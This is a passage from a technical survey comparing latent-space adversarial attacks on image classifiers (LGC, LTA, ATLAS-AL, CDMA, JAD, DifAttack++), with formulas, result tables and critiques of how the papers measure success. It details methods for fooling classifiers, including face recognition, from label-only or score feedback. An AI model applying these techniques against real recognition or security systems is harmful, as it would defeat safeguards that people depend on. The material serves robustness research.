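Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared Latent-HSJA with ordinary HSJA, which works on pixels, on a face-recognition model. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, Latent-HSJA rose from 0.719 after 1,000 queries to 0.811 after 10,000, while HSJA rose from 0.569 to 0.821. One would expect HSJA to overtake Latent-HSJA if reconstruction error stops the latent attack from getting closer. By LPIPS, where lower values mean greater similarity, Latent-HSJA was still closer after 10,000 queries, at 0.053 against 0.067.

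### Latent Geometric Chords: subtracting the reconstruction error

Khine and colleagues designed an attack in which the reconstruction error cancels. Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), from May 2026, encodes the photograph $x$ as $z_s$ and submits

$$x'=x+G(z)-G(z_s),$$

with pixel values clipped to the valid range. Suppose a pixel is 0.62 in the photograph and 0.55 in the reconstruction, and moving the code raises its decoded value to 0.58. An ordinary latent attack would submit 0.58, which is darker than the photograph even though the move made the pixel lighter. LGC submits $0.62+0.03=0.65$. When the code hasn't moved, it submits the photograph exactly. The name comes from the difference $G(z)-G(z_s)$, which joins two points on the curved surface of the generator's outputs, as a chord joins two points on a circle.

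Because LGC adds a decoded change to the photograph, its output may not lie on the generator's surface. The output is the decoded image $G(z)$ plus the detail that the autoencoder lost, $x-G(z_s)$. That detail stays where it was in the photograph, so if the new code shifts an outline, the fine edge of the old outline remains. Khine and colleagues argue that the perturbations keep their meaning because $G(z_s)$ and $G(z)$ both lie on the surface. The leftover detail hardly matters for small changes, but nothing ensures that the sum looks natural when the change is large.

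They also argue that chords give the search more room. If codes have $k$ numbers, the set of all chords between any two decoded images has a dimension of at most $2k$, and they credit this larger space with speeding up the attack. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and it lets both ends of the chord vary. In an attack on one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed, so the images that LGC can submit are, apart from clipping, the generator's surface shifted by a constant. The shift adds no dimensions, but it makes the surface pass exactly through the photograph, which is enough to explain why the images get so close to the original.

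LGC uses only the classifier's predicted labels. For an untargeted attack, it moves in a random direction in latent space until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the boundary. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary from small random perturbations, using 30 in the first round and more in later ones. It then follows a method from CGBA, a pixel-space attack. It draws a semicircle from the current boundary point back to $z_s$, bending toward the estimated direction, and searches it for the point where the label changes.

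Suppose the photograph's code is at (0, 0) and the boundary point is at (4, 0). A point on the semicircle at an angle $\psi$ from the line between them is $4\cos\psi$ from the photograph's code, so 3.46 at 30 degrees and 2 at 60 degrees. Every point on the arc is at least as close to the photograph's code as the boundary point is. One end of the arc fools the target and the other is the photograph itself, so the arc must cross a boundary, which the attack finds by repeatedly halving the angle. This ensures that the change to the code never grows, but the change to the image still can, because the decoder may turn a shorter move into a larger visible change.

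Khine and colleagues tested LGC on 200 ImageNet photographs per classifier. One classifier was a vision transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the perturbation's average length and LPIPS after 5,000 queries in untargeted attacks.

| Target | LGC | CGBA | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.85, 0.017 | 13.92, 0.217 | 8.58, 0.147 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.92, 0.010 | 12.60, 0.195 | 5.78, 0.092 |
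| VGG16 | 4.09, 0.019 | 5.99, 0.099 | 3.94, 0.069 |
| ViT | 3.89, 0.015 | 2.96, 0.043 | 7.50, 0.132 |

CGBA is the best comparison because it uses nearly the same search without an autoencoder. LGC's LPIPS was 3 to 20 times lower on every target. On the ViT, CGBA's LPIPS was nearly three times as high, even though its perturbations were about a quarter shorter. The autoencoder evidently directs the search toward changes with low LPIPS, not just small changes. A perturbation of length 2.85 spread over 150,528 pixel values typically changes each value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale.

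Targeted attacks changed the images more. On ResNet-50, the average length of the change after 10,000 queries was 12.8, or about 8 steps per pixel value. The best competing attack, HSJA, reached 21.6, which is 1.7 times as long. Khine and colleagues describe a sixfold reduction compared with the state of the art, which matches the comparison with CGBA, at 77.9. The attack's LPIPS was 0.075, compared with 0.290 for HSJA.

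A targeted attack also needs a starting code that already produces the chosen label, but a picture of the target class may lose that label once LGC adds the missing detail of a different photograph. In that case, Khine and colleagues adjust the code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. They don't name the classifier that supplies the gradients, but an attacker who sees only the target model's labels would need a surrogate model for this step.

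The autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet, but LGC also worked on photographs of places and faces. In the face-recognition test, LGC reached a similarity of 0.9999 after 10,000 queries, while Latent-HSJA levelled off near 0.81. In a gender-classification test on the same photographs, Latent-HSJA had the better LPIPS after 1,000 queries (0.052 against 0.111), but LGC overtook it by 3,000. Removing reconstruction error helps most when the adversarial image is already so close to the original that this error is the main remaining difference.

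### Latent Transfer Attack: searching without queries

Shaar and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion's reconstruction error for Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), from March 2026. LTA sends no trial queries. The attacker encodes the photograph, changes the code by gradient descent against a surrogate model, and submits the decoded image in the hope that it also fools the target.

The loss has two parts:

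$$\mathcal L(z)=-\,\mathbb E_t\big[\ell\big(f(t(G(z))),y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\big(|x'_i-x_i|-\varepsilon,\;0\big).$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate, $\ell$ is its classification loss for the correct label $y$, and $x'=G(z)$ is the decoded image. Minimising $\mathcal L$ increases the surrogate's loss. The average is over random resizings and croppings $t$, four at each of the 150 steps, so that the attack still works if the target preprocesses images differently. The sum penalises pixels that change by more than $\varepsilon=16/255$, with $\lambda=10$. Every ten steps, the attack also blurs the change to the code, which removes small artefacts that would otherwise build up.

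With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled nine classifiers, including the surrogate, on an average of 89.9% of images. The best of seven other transfer attacks reached 83.4%. LTA's advantage was largest on vision transformers. It fooled one of them on 71.3% of images, while no other attack exceeded 49.5%. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which tends to produce smooth changes. Coarse changes affect features that different kinds of network share, whereas fine noise tends to exploit features specific to one kind. They measured the perturbations and found that LTA's contain less fine detail than those of the other attacks.

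LTA may also succeed more often because it changes images more. If no pixel changes by more than 16/255, the PSNR can't fall below 24.05 dB. LTA's average was 22.26, so its images exceeded that limit, while the six pixel-space attacks in the comparison averaged between 25.0 and 27.0. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA's lead grew to 19 points, but its PSNR fell to 18.75. At that PSNR, a pixel value typically changes by 29/255, about twice as much as under ILPD, the attack with the next-highest success rate. The tests don't show how well LTA would transfer if it kept to the same limit as the others.

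The penalty is too weak to enforce that limit. If every pixel value were 0.02 over, the penalty would add only 0.2 to the loss, while lowering the surrogate's confidence in the right label from 50% to 5% reduces the loss by 2.3. The success rate therefore stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as $\varepsilon$ went from 4/255 to 32/255. An ablation with ResNet-50 as the surrogate shows which parts of the attack matter.

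| Version | Success rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code only | 96.8% | 19.87 |
| With the penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 |
| With random resizing and cropping | 98.1% | 19.31 |
| With blurring | 82.0% | 22.98 |
| All three | 89.9% | 22.26 |

Blurring does most to keep the image close to the photograph, and costs about 15 points of success when added alone.

LTA also illustrates why a generator's output need not look natural. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder encodes each of the 256 by 256 images that Shaar and colleagues used as 4,096 numbers, far more than the 20 or so dimensions in which natural images of one class seem to vary. A code this large lets the autoencoder reproduce almost any photograph fairly well, but most changes to the code produce images that don't look like real photographs.

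### Sampling failures without a starting photograph

An attacker who doesn't need to start from a particular photograph can avoid reconstruction error. The attacker uses a generator to produce images of a chosen class, such as stingrays, and searches its latent codes for one whose image the classifier labels as something else. The image doesn't have to stay close to an original, and the chosen class serves as its true label.

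*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) searches the codes of class-conditional GANs this way. Its evolutionary algorithm uses the classifier's scores to keep the codes whose images leave the classifier most unsure, then recombines them and adds random changes. Of all the images the search produced, up to 35% of the digits and up to 75% of the object images counted as attacks. These figures are not comparable to success rates for attacks on given photographs. The search also favours ambiguous digits that a person might misread, such as one halfway between a 4 and a 9.

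Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, had a different aim. For testing a classifier's security, they wanted a varied sample of its failures, not one example found as quickly as possible. Their method, published in October 2026, uses the target's scores to map which parts of the latent space fool it. The map is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried code and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Each round goes as follows:

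1. Fit the model to all the codes tried so far.
2. Fit a second model to the first one's errors on a separate set of random codes, and subtract the predicted error.
3. Choose small boxes in latent space, called trust regions. Some lie where the model expects the classifier's answer to flip, and others where it expects the attack to succeed clearly.
4. Query codes inside the boxes, add the results to the data, and start again.

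The correction in step 2 matters most when the code is long. On an artificial test function with 100 dimensions, the model identified 5% of the high-scoring region without the correction and 44% with it, using the same total number of queries.

Gibson and colleagues gave each method 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of source and target classes. On a standard ImageNet classifier, ATLAS-AL found at least one failure for 85% of the pairs, and an average of 86 failures per pair. NES succeeded for 90% of the pairs and averaged 176 failures, while SignHunter succeeded for 95% and averaged 184. However, ATLAS-AL's failures were more varied. To measure this, they divided the typical distance from a failure to its nearest neighbour by the average distance between all failures. The ratio was 0.65 for ATLAS-AL and 0.31 for SignHunter, whose failures were mostly slight variations of each other. NES came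 close at 0.63, but its failures occupied a smaller part of the space. ATLAS-AL offers little to someone who wants only one adversarial image, because a Bayesian optimisation attack found its first one sooner on all five classifiers.

Random sampling did surprisingly well in these tests. Without any search, 650 random codes contained a failure for 60% of the pairs on the standard ImageNet classifier. Gibson and colleagues' examples suggest both that the classifier makes many ordinary mistakes on generated images and that the generator often draws something other than what was requested. The stingrays that the classifier took for great white sharks were in open water, which suggests that it relies on the background. Some of the images it took for goldfish had petals, feathers and fin-like orange shapes, and it isn't obvious what a person would call them. No person checked the labels, so the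 counts include an unknown number of images on which the classifier's answer was reasonable.

### CDMA and JAD: diffusion models that learn from adversarial examples

All the generators so far learned from clean images. In *Boosting Black-box Attack to Deep Neural Networks with Conditional Diffusion Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained one on adversarial examples instead. (This is not the group that designed DifAttack++.) Their attack, CDMA, first uses ordinary white-box attacks on local models to create pairs of clean and adversarial images. A diffusion model then learns to turn random noise into the adversarial image, guided by the clean one.

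To attack a new photograph, CDMA draws noise, turns it into a complete image, clips the image's difference from the photograph to the budget and submits the result. If the target still gives the right label, CDMA draws new noise and tries again. Failed attempts don't influence later ones, so CDMA hardly searches. Liu and colleagues report success rates above 99% in untargeted attacks on three datasets at a budget of 16/255, usually with a single query. Like CG-Attack, CDMA in effect samples from a conditional adversarial distribution and works mostly by transfer.

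In this approach, decoding a whole image no longer means staying on the data manifold. The decoder imitates the output of pixel-space attacks. The evidence in the previous section indicates that such images lie off the manifold, so even a perfect imitation would too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, moved this idea into the latent space of Stable Diffusion. Their attack, JAD, learns from adversarial examples made on two surrogates, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer. Training also uses attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that each surrogate relies on, to steer the changes toward parts that matter to both. JAD is meant to fool either kind of network. Li and colleagues compared it with CDMA and MCG under a limit of 1,000 queries. The table gives success rates and mean queries as ranges over three CNNs or three transformers.

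| Test | JAD | CDMA | MCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, CNNs | 98.5–99.8%, 2–6 | 99.1–99.7%, 4–7 | 95.3–97.3%, 32–67 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, transformers | 93.6–97.2%, 8–10 | 90.6–94.1%, 4–20 | 64.3–84.2%, 148–197 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, CNNs | 83.6–89.5%, 11–17 | 80.2–87.4%, 24–27 | 67.6–70.5%, 362–387 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, transformers | 78.3–82.6%, 33–46 | 61.2–80.1%, 24–37 | 15.8–23.3%, 339–342 |
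| ImageNet subset, targeted, CNNs | 93.7%, 2–4 | not tested | 4.3–28.9%, 255–404 |
| ImageNet subset, targeted, transformers | 47.1–57.1%, 12–27 | not tested | 1.9–7.1%, 314–400 |

On CIFAR-10, JAD's advantage over CDMA is modest except in targeted attacks on transformers, where JAD succeeds more often but needs more queries. Since only JAD had a transformer among its surrogates, some of that difference may come from the extra surrogate rather than the latent space or the attention maps. Li and colleagues left CDMA out of the ImageNet tests because it took too long to train. CDMA runs 2,000 denoising steps on the full-size image, while JAD runs 50 on a compressed code.

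The ImageNet results are hard to interpret. Against ResNet-50, JAD's targeted attacks took fewer queries on average than its untargeted ones (2.4 against 3.3), although forcing a chosen label is normally harder than causing any error, and the other means in the table follow that pattern. The limit on the perturbation may partly explain this. Li and colleagues state a budget of 16/255, but they apply it to the latent code when they describe the attack. Changing each number in the code by 16/255 can change the decoded pixels by much more than that, or by less. If the tests also limited the code rather than the pixels, JAD's figures aren't comparable with those of attacks that applied the budget to pixels.

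It is also unclear what information JAD uses from the target, because *Latent Danger Zone* describes the attack in three ways. In the first, the generator produces the adversarial image in a single pass, with no feedback. In the second, the attacker decodes several candidates at every denoising step and keeps the one with the best score from the target. In the third, the published algorithm, the surrogates provide the direction, the target returns only a label, and no step calls the diffusion model. The second version would be hard to reconcile with averages of two to four queries, because scoring several candidates at each of 50 steps takes more than a hundred.

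### What keeps the result close to the original

These attacks limit the change to the photograph in different places, and the limits aren't equally strict.

| Attack | Feedback from the target | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' search | Label | Looks for the nearest code that works |
| AdvFlow | Scores | Clips pixels to the budget |
| Latent-HSJA | Label | Shrinks the move in latent space |
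| LGC | Label | Shrinks the move and adds only the decoded difference |
| CDMA | Label | Clips pixels to the budget |
| LTA | None | Penalises pixels over the budget and blurs the code |
| JAD | Unclear | Bounds the change to each number in the code |
| ATLAS-AL | Scores | Keeps codes near the generator's average |

Clipping the pixels gives the firmest guarantee, because no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the decoder does. With a small $\varepsilon$, a person will almost always give the same label. But the clipped image may be one that the generator would never produce. An attacker can't always have both a strict pixel limit and an unaltered decoded image. With reconstruction error as large as Stable Diffusion's, there may be no decoded image inside the limit.

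A bound on the code limits the pixels only indirectly. If the decoder never stretches a distance by more than a factor $K$, then

$$\|G(z+\zeta)-G(z)\|\le K\|\zeta\| .$$

For a deep network, $K$ is usually unknown, and the best provable value may be far too large to be useful. In practice, attackers choose a bound by looking at the images, as Xiao and colleagues did. A box around the generator's average code, as in ATLAS-AL, instead excludes unusual codes, from which generators tend to produce poor images. It does not guarantee that the decoded image is close to any photograph.

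Attacks that shrink the move as they go, such as LGC, don't guarantee any particular distance in advance. They always have an image that fools the classifier and keep improving it until the queries run out, so their results mean little without the number of queries used. If the code could return all the way to $z_s$, the change to the image would vanish for LGC, but the reconstruction error would remain for Latent-HSJA.

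A penalty on visible differences gives no guarantee either, because the attack can accept a higher penalty in return for fooling the classifier. Shaar and colleagues' comparison of LTA with DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion-based transfer attack that optimises for perceptual similarity, suggests that the penalty's weight makes a large difference. DiffAttack's LPIPS was 0.124, about half of LTA's 0.235. When eight participants judged single images as original or modified, they took 91.5% of clean photographs for originals, 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and only 19.0% of LTA's. The figure for GI-FGSM, a pixel-space attack, was about the same as LTA's, at 19.2%. The trade-off was a lower success rate over the nine classifiers, 51.1% for DiffAttack against 89.9% for LTA.

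## DifAttack: separating what fools the classifier from what people see

Clipping keeps a decoded image within the pixel budget, but it can waste queries. Suppose the budget is 12/255, or about 0.047, and one code would lighten a pixel by 0.10 and another by 0.15. After clipping, both lighten it by 0.047, so submitting the second image reveals nothing new about that pixel. Liu and colleagues raised this objection to AdvFlow, TREMBA and CG-Attack in their DifAttack paper (AAAI 2024). All three attacks change the whole code, which can push many pixels past the budget. Clipping then undoes part of each change, so the search needs extra queries.

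The objection applies to AdvFlow, which clips every image it decodes. It applies less well to TREMBA, whose tanh keeps the perturbation within the budget, though the flat ends of the tanh can waste queries in a similar way. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much clipping weakens any of the three attacks, and DifAttack clips its images too.

DifAttack tries to change what the classifier responds to while barely changing what people see. Liu and colleagues argue that an image's power to fool a classifier depends mostly on the classifier's decision boundaries, whereas its appearance depends on the image itself. If so, an autoencoder could make the attack possible by learning to store the two separately. This premise is doubtful for targeted attacks, since the class-like features in perturbations from generators like TREMBA's are also part of an image's appearance, even if they are faint.

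### Training by swapping parts

DifAttack's encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a code $z$. One small network computes an adversarial part $A(z)$ from this code, and another computes a visual part $V(z)$. A third network, $M$, combines the two parts, and the decoder $D$ turns the result into an image. $A$ and $V$ both read the whole code, so the architecture allows the two parts to carry the same information. Any separation has to come from training.

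The training data are pairs of images. For each clean photograph $x$, Liu and colleagues use projected gradient descent to make an adversarial version $x^*$ that fools a randomly chosen surrogate. The autoencoder encodes both images, giving $z$ and $z^*$, and swaps their parts:

$$x_f=D\big(M(V(z^*),A(z))\big),\qquad x_f^*=D\big(M(V(z),A(z^*))\big).$$

The image $x_f$ has the visual part of the adversarial version and the adversarial part of the clean one. It should look like $x^*$, but the surrogates should label it correctly. The image $x_f^*$ should look like the clean photograph but fool every surrogate. With $N$ surrogates, the loss for the swapped images is

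$$L_{\text{swap}}=\|x^*-x_f\|_2+\|x-x_f^*\|_2+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(L_j^{\text{right}}(x_f)+L_j^{\text{wrong}}(x_f^*)\Big).$$

Here $L_j^{\text{wrong}}$ is the untargeted margin loss on surrogate $j$, and $L_j^{\text{right}}$ is the same loss with the difference between the scores reversed. If the correct class scores 6 and the best wrong class scores 4, $L_j^{\text{wrong}}$ is 2 and $L_j^{\text{right}}$ is −2. A further loss requires the autoencoder to reproduce both images when it doesn't swap anything:

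$$L_{\text{rec}}=\big\|x-D(M(V(z),A(z)))\big\|_2+\big\|x^*-D(M(V(z^*),A(z^*)))\big\|_2 .$$

Training minimises the sum of the two losses. The choice of white-box attack for making the pairs has little effect on the number of queries needed. Targeted attacks on VGG-16 averaged 2,246 queries with pairs from projected gradient descent and 2,227 with pairs from another standard method.

The swap is a weaker test of separation than it seems, because $x$ and $x^*$ look almost the same. If the adversarial part contained the whole image and the decoder ignored the visual part, $x_f$ would be $x$, which has the right label, and $x_f^*$ would be $x^*$, which fools at least one surrogate. Each would differ from the image it is supposed to resemble only by the original perturbation. An autoencoder could do fairly well on this loss without separating anything, so evidence for separation has to come from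 tests on the trained network.

### Searching in pixels and decoding from parts

During the attack, DifAttack keeps the photograph's visual part and looks for an adversarial part that fools the target. One might expect it to run NES on the numbers in $A(z)$. Instead, it draws Gaussian noise in pixel space and lets the encoder turn each noisy photograph into an adversarial part. With $\mu$ for the centre of the noise, each round goes as follows:

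1. Draw noise images $\delta_i=\mu+\sigma u_i$, usually 8 for an untargeted attack or 12 for a targeted one, with $\sigma=0.1$.
2. Encode each $x+\delta_i$ and keep only its adversarial part.
3. Combine that with the visual part of the clean photograph, decode the result and clip it to the budget: $x'_i=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(D(M(V(E(x)),A(E(x+\delta_i))))\big)$.
4. Submit the images and stop if one succeeds. Otherwise, standardise the losses, as NATTACK does, and use them to update $\mu$ by NES.

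The noise can exceed the budget. Its standard deviation of 0.1 is about twice the budget for each pixel value, and the published algorithm also starts $\mu$ at a random image with a standard deviation of 1. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so the encoder at first receives a photograph largely obscured by noise. The submitted image can still look like the photograph because it takes its visual part from the clean version.

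DifAttack therefore searches a much larger space than TREMBA. For ImageNet, $\mu$ has 150,528 numbers, compared with 1,568 in TREMBA's code. By the cosine formula, 12 draws give an estimate whose cosine with the best direction is about 0.009. Any reduction in queries must come from what the autoencoder does to the noise. Progress also depends on how steeply the loss falls along the best direction, and an autoencoder that turns noise into patterns classifiers respond to can make the loss fall much more steeply.

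Comparing DifAttack with NATTACK roughly tests this explanation, since NATTACK uses a similar update without the autoencoder. Against four ImageNet classifiers, DifAttack took 90 to 165 queries in untargeted attacks, or 5 to 6 times fewer than NATTACK. In targeted attacks, it took 1,901 to 3,201 queries, or 2 to 3 times fewer. On CIFAR-10, DifAttack's targeted attacks took 414 to 736 queries, while CG-Attack's took 1,309 to 2,673. CG-Attack took slightly fewer queries in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average of 59 compared with DifAttack's 69.

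### DifAttack++: two autoencoders and a better start

Liu and colleagues released an extended version, DifAttack++, later in 2024. It makes three main changes.

DifAttack++ has two autoencoders with the same architecture but different weights, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Liu and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold of clean images and have a higher intrinsic dimension, which makes them harder for a network to model. During training, the autoencoders exchange parts. For example, the adversarial autoencoder learns to combine its own adversarial part with a visual part from the clean autoencoder.

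DifAttack++ also splits the code twice, because the parts may still be mixed after one split. The second split extracts a visual and an adversarial component from each part produced by the first. DifAttack++ then combines the two visual components into the final visual part, and the two adversarial components into the final adversarial part.

In the closed-set setting, DifAttack++ also starts its search from an adversarial example instead of the clean photograph. The attacker makes this example before sending any queries, by attacking all the surrogates with a white-box method designed for transfer. The search takes its visual part from this example too. In the open-set setting, such an example would probably transfer poorly, so the search still starts from the clean photograph.

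The 2024 ablation adds these changes one at a time. Its figures are averages over four older ImageNet classifiers: GoogLeNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet.

| Version | Targeted queries | Untargeted queries |
|---|---|---|
| DifAttack | 2,535 | 134 |
| With two autoencoders | 2,367 | 111 |
| With a second split as well | 2,150 | 92 |
| With a third split as well | 2,331 | 99 |
| With two splits and the transferred start | 1,211 | 58 |

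The transferred start accounts for about 70% of the total reduction in targeted queries. The two autoencoders reduced them by only 7%, but they trained faster. In a test with EfficientNet-B3 as the target, training both took about 4 hours on one graphics card, compared with about a day for DifAttack's single autoencoder. DifAttack was also more likely to overfit to its surrogates, so longer training made the attack on the target slower.

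Two autoencoders have more parameters than one, but the extra capacity is unlikely to explain the gain. Each autoencoder in the two-autoencoder row had the same architecture as DifAttack's, so the decoder that produced the submitted images was no larger.

### What the second autoencoder says about the manifold

In the closed-set setting, DifAttack++ uses only the autoencoder trained on adversarial images. In the open-set setting, it takes the visual part from the autoencoder trained on clean images and does everything else, including decoding, with the adversarial one. Liu and colleagues chose this to keep the result close to other adversarial images. If latent attacks worked best by staying on the data manifold, a decoder trained only on clean images should be an advantage, but DifAttack++ doesn't use one in either setting.

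This design works slightly better than a single shared autoencoder, which fits the earlier evidence that most of a classifier's weak points within a small pixel budget lie off the manifold. With a limit of 12/255, an attack can do little to change an object's shape but has plenty of room to add patterns that don't occur in photographs. DifAttack++ decodes whole images, but its results give no reason to think those images lie closer to the manifold than TREMBA's do.

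The gain shows that adversarial images differ from clean ones in ways that a network can learn, but it doesn't prove that they are off the manifold. An autoencoder trained only on night-time photographs would probably reproduce them better than one trained on all kinds of photographs, even though night-time photographs are on the manifold. The adversarial images used in training also come from one attack method and a few surrogates, so the second autoencoder may partly be learning patterns specific to that method.

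In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pursue the opposite aim. They argue that attacks using diffusion models lose effectiveness when accumulated errors push their images off the data manifold. Their attack follows the diffusion model's own manifold and makes changes at several stages of denoising. They report 10–20% better transfer to normally trained classifiers and a 16.7% improvement in LPIPS. The comparison doesn't isolate the manifold's role, because making changes at several stages could help by itself. Staying close to a generator's manifold may still be useful to an attacker who sends no trial queries and wants realistic images, even if it doesn't help a score-based search within a strict pixel limit.

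### Results on older and newer classifiers

The strongest competitor in Liu and colleagues' tests was MCGSquare, their name for MCG combined with Square Attack. They compared the attacks on the four older classifiers from the ablation and on four newer or larger ones: Swin-V2-T, EfficientNet-B3, ResNet101 and ConvNeXt. In each test, they attacked one classifier and used the other three in its group as surrogates. The budget was 12/255, the limit was 10,000 queries, and the target class was "tow truck". The table gives average success rates and query counts from the 2024 version.

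| Attack | Older, targeted | Older, untargeted | Newer, targeted | Newer, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCGSquare | 98.6%, 1,933 | 100%, 80 | 92.4%, 3,733 | 99.8%, 335 |
| DifAttack | 98.8%, 2,535 | 100%, 134 | 76.3%, 5,652 | 99.8%, 599 |
| DifAttack++ | 99.6%, 1,211 | 100%, 58 | 93.5%, 2,619 | 99.9%, 196 |

In targeted attacks, DifAttack++ took 37% fewer queries than MCGSquare on the older classifiers and 30% fewer on the newer ones. Its lead varied widely between classifiers. On Swin-V2-T, a vision transformer, DifAttack++ took 986 queries and MCGSquare 2,352. On EfficientNet-B3, they were almost equal, at 3,711 and 3,738, and MCGSquare succeeded slightly more often (95% against 92%). In untargeted attacks on the older classifiers, DifAttack++'s whole lead came from GoogLeNet, where it took 80 queries and MCGSquare 174. MCGSquare took slightly fewer on the other three.

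On the older classifiers, DifAttack++'s lead also depended on its transferred start. With two autoencoders and two splits but a clean start, it took 2,150 queries for targeted attacks and 92 for untargeted ones, more than MCGSquare in both cases. MCGSquare also begins with a perturbation prepared on surrogates, so it is fair to give DifAttack++ a transferred start. But the tests don't show how well a plain pixel-space search would do from the same starting image. If Square Attack did nearly as well from there, the separated code would explain much less of the lead.

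The original DifAttack did poorly on some of the newer classifiers. Its targeted attacks succeeded on 50% of images against ResNet101 and 62% against EfficientNet-B3, compared with 97% or more against every older classifier. DifAttack++ raised these rates to 82% and 92%. An adversarial part learned from three surrogates evidently doesn't work equally well against every new architecture.

### Targets with unfamiliar classes

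An open-set target tests the autoencoders better because the attacker has no transferred starting point. Liu and colleagues expect DifAttack to do well here because its code must also reconstruct images.

In the first such tests, they trained the autoencoder and surrogates on CIFAR-10 and attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, leaving out classes that overlapped. DifAttack's untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 98.5% of images and took 39 to 386 queries. Its targeted attacks succeeded on 86% to 97% and took 1,382 to 2,980 queries, while CG-Attack's succeeded on 63% to 90% and took 3,189 to 5,586. DifAttack's lead over SignHunter was smaller. SignHunter succeeded on 81.5% to 96.5% of images, and DifAttack took 18% to 33% fewer queries.

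The DifAttack++ experiments attacked CLIP models, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of possible classes. The surrogates were three ImageNet classifiers. One CLIP model classified dishes in the Food101 photographs, and a larger one classified household objects in ObjectNet, photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. All the attacks in the table were untargeted.

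| Attack | Food101 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| DifAttack++ | 100%, 84 | 100%, 213 |
| DifAttack | 100%, 132 | 100%, 239 |
| SimBA | 100%, 157 | 86.5%, 2,636 |
| NATTACK | 100%, 342 | 100%, 554 |
| NES | 100%, 614 | 96.5%, 1,665 |

NATTACK needed 2.6 to 4 times as many queries as DifAttack++, so the autoencoders still help when the classes are unfamiliar and the attack has no transferred start. Together, the second autoencoder and second split reduced the query count on ObjectNet by only 26 compared with the original DifAttack. The comparison omits Square Attack, the obvious baseline.

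Targeted attacks on such models would probably be much harder. On CIFAR-100, DifAttack's targeted attacks already took at least seven times as many queries as its untargeted ones. The autoencoders are trained on untargeted adversarial examples, so they learn to move an image away from its correct class. Reaching a particular class that no surrogate has learned takes more specific patterns, which the decoder may never have learned to produce.

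### How clean is the separation?

Liu and colleagues tested the separation by combining the visual part of one photograph with the adversarial part of another. This is a stricter test of appearance than the swaps in training, because the two photographs look nothing alike. In the three pairs they show, the result closely resembled whichever photograph supplied the visual part. The adversarial part therefore doesn't carry the whole picture, though it could have done so under the training loss alone.

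The adversarial part does carry something related to the picture's content. When Liu and colleagues replaced only that part, the image changed most around the main object, such as a black stork or a dining table. They take this as a sign that the adversarial part is tied to the regions classifiers rely on. It also means that this part faintly affects the objects people look at. Because both photographs were clean, the swap could not transfer any power to fool a classifier. The experiment therefore tests which part controls appearance, but not which part controls the classifier's answer.

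In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how each part affects the classifier's answer by adding random noise to that part, leaving the other alone and decoding the result. As the noise grew stronger, the share of images that fooled the classifier rose faster when the noise was in the adversarial part. But they didn't limit how much the noise changed the pixels. The same amount of noise may alter the image more when it is in the adversarial part, and larger changes fool classifiers more often. A fair comparison would keep the visible change the same for both parts and then count the classifier's errors.

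An ablation of DifAttack's splitting module has a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues split the code into two random halves instead of using $A$, $V$ and $M$, untargeted attacks on four classifiers took between 930 and 2,324 queries, compared with 90 to 179 for the full version. But the reconstruction error also rose from about 10 to about 50. If these figures are Euclidean lengths for one image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical error per pixel value rose from 0.026 to 0.13. That is nearly three times the budget, so clipping would have altered most of the decoded image. Poor reconstruction alone could have slowed the attack, whether or not the halves separated anything.

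The transferred start gives some reason to doubt that DifAttack fully separates the two parts. If $\mu$ starts as static with a standard deviation of 1, as the published algorithm states, the static swamps a perturbation of at most 0.047 before the encoder computes the adversarial part. Most of the benefit of the transferred start would then have to come through the visual part, which is supposed to have little effect on the classifier. Other researchers could check this with the code and trained weights that Liu and colleagues have published. They would combine the visual part of a transferred adversarial example with the adversarial part of the clean photograph and count how often the result still fools the target.

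## How many queries latent-space attacks save

The papers behind these attacks count queries in different ways, and the differences are large enough to change which attack comes out ahead.

### What a failed attack costs

An attack fails on an image when it uses its whole query limit without finding an adversarial example. An average query count can leave out these failures or count them at the limit. If they are counted at a limit of 10,000 or 50,000 queries, a few failures can add more queries to the total than all the successes combined.

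Let $s$ be an attack's success rate, $q$ its average number of queries on the images where it succeeds, and $Q$ the query limit. Feng and colleagues report $q$ for CG-Attack and its competitors, so failures don't affect their averages. Liu and colleagues, who designed DifAttack, count every failure at the limit:

$$q_{\text{all}}=s\,q+(1-s)\,Q .$$

Counting failed attacks more than doubles CG-Attack's average query count on ResNet-18. The attack succeeded on 97.3% of images and used 210.4 queries on average when it did. For every 1,000 images, the 973 successes took about 204,700 queries. The 27 failures, at the limit of 10,000 queries each, added 270,000, which is more than half of the total of about 474,700. The average over all images is therefore about 475, the same figure that Liu and colleagues give in their comparison.

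Huang and Zhang use a third rule for TREMBA. If $s_{\max}$ is the success rate of the most successful attack in the comparison, they report

$$q^*=\frac{s\,q+(s_{\max}-s)\,Q}{s_{\max}} .$$

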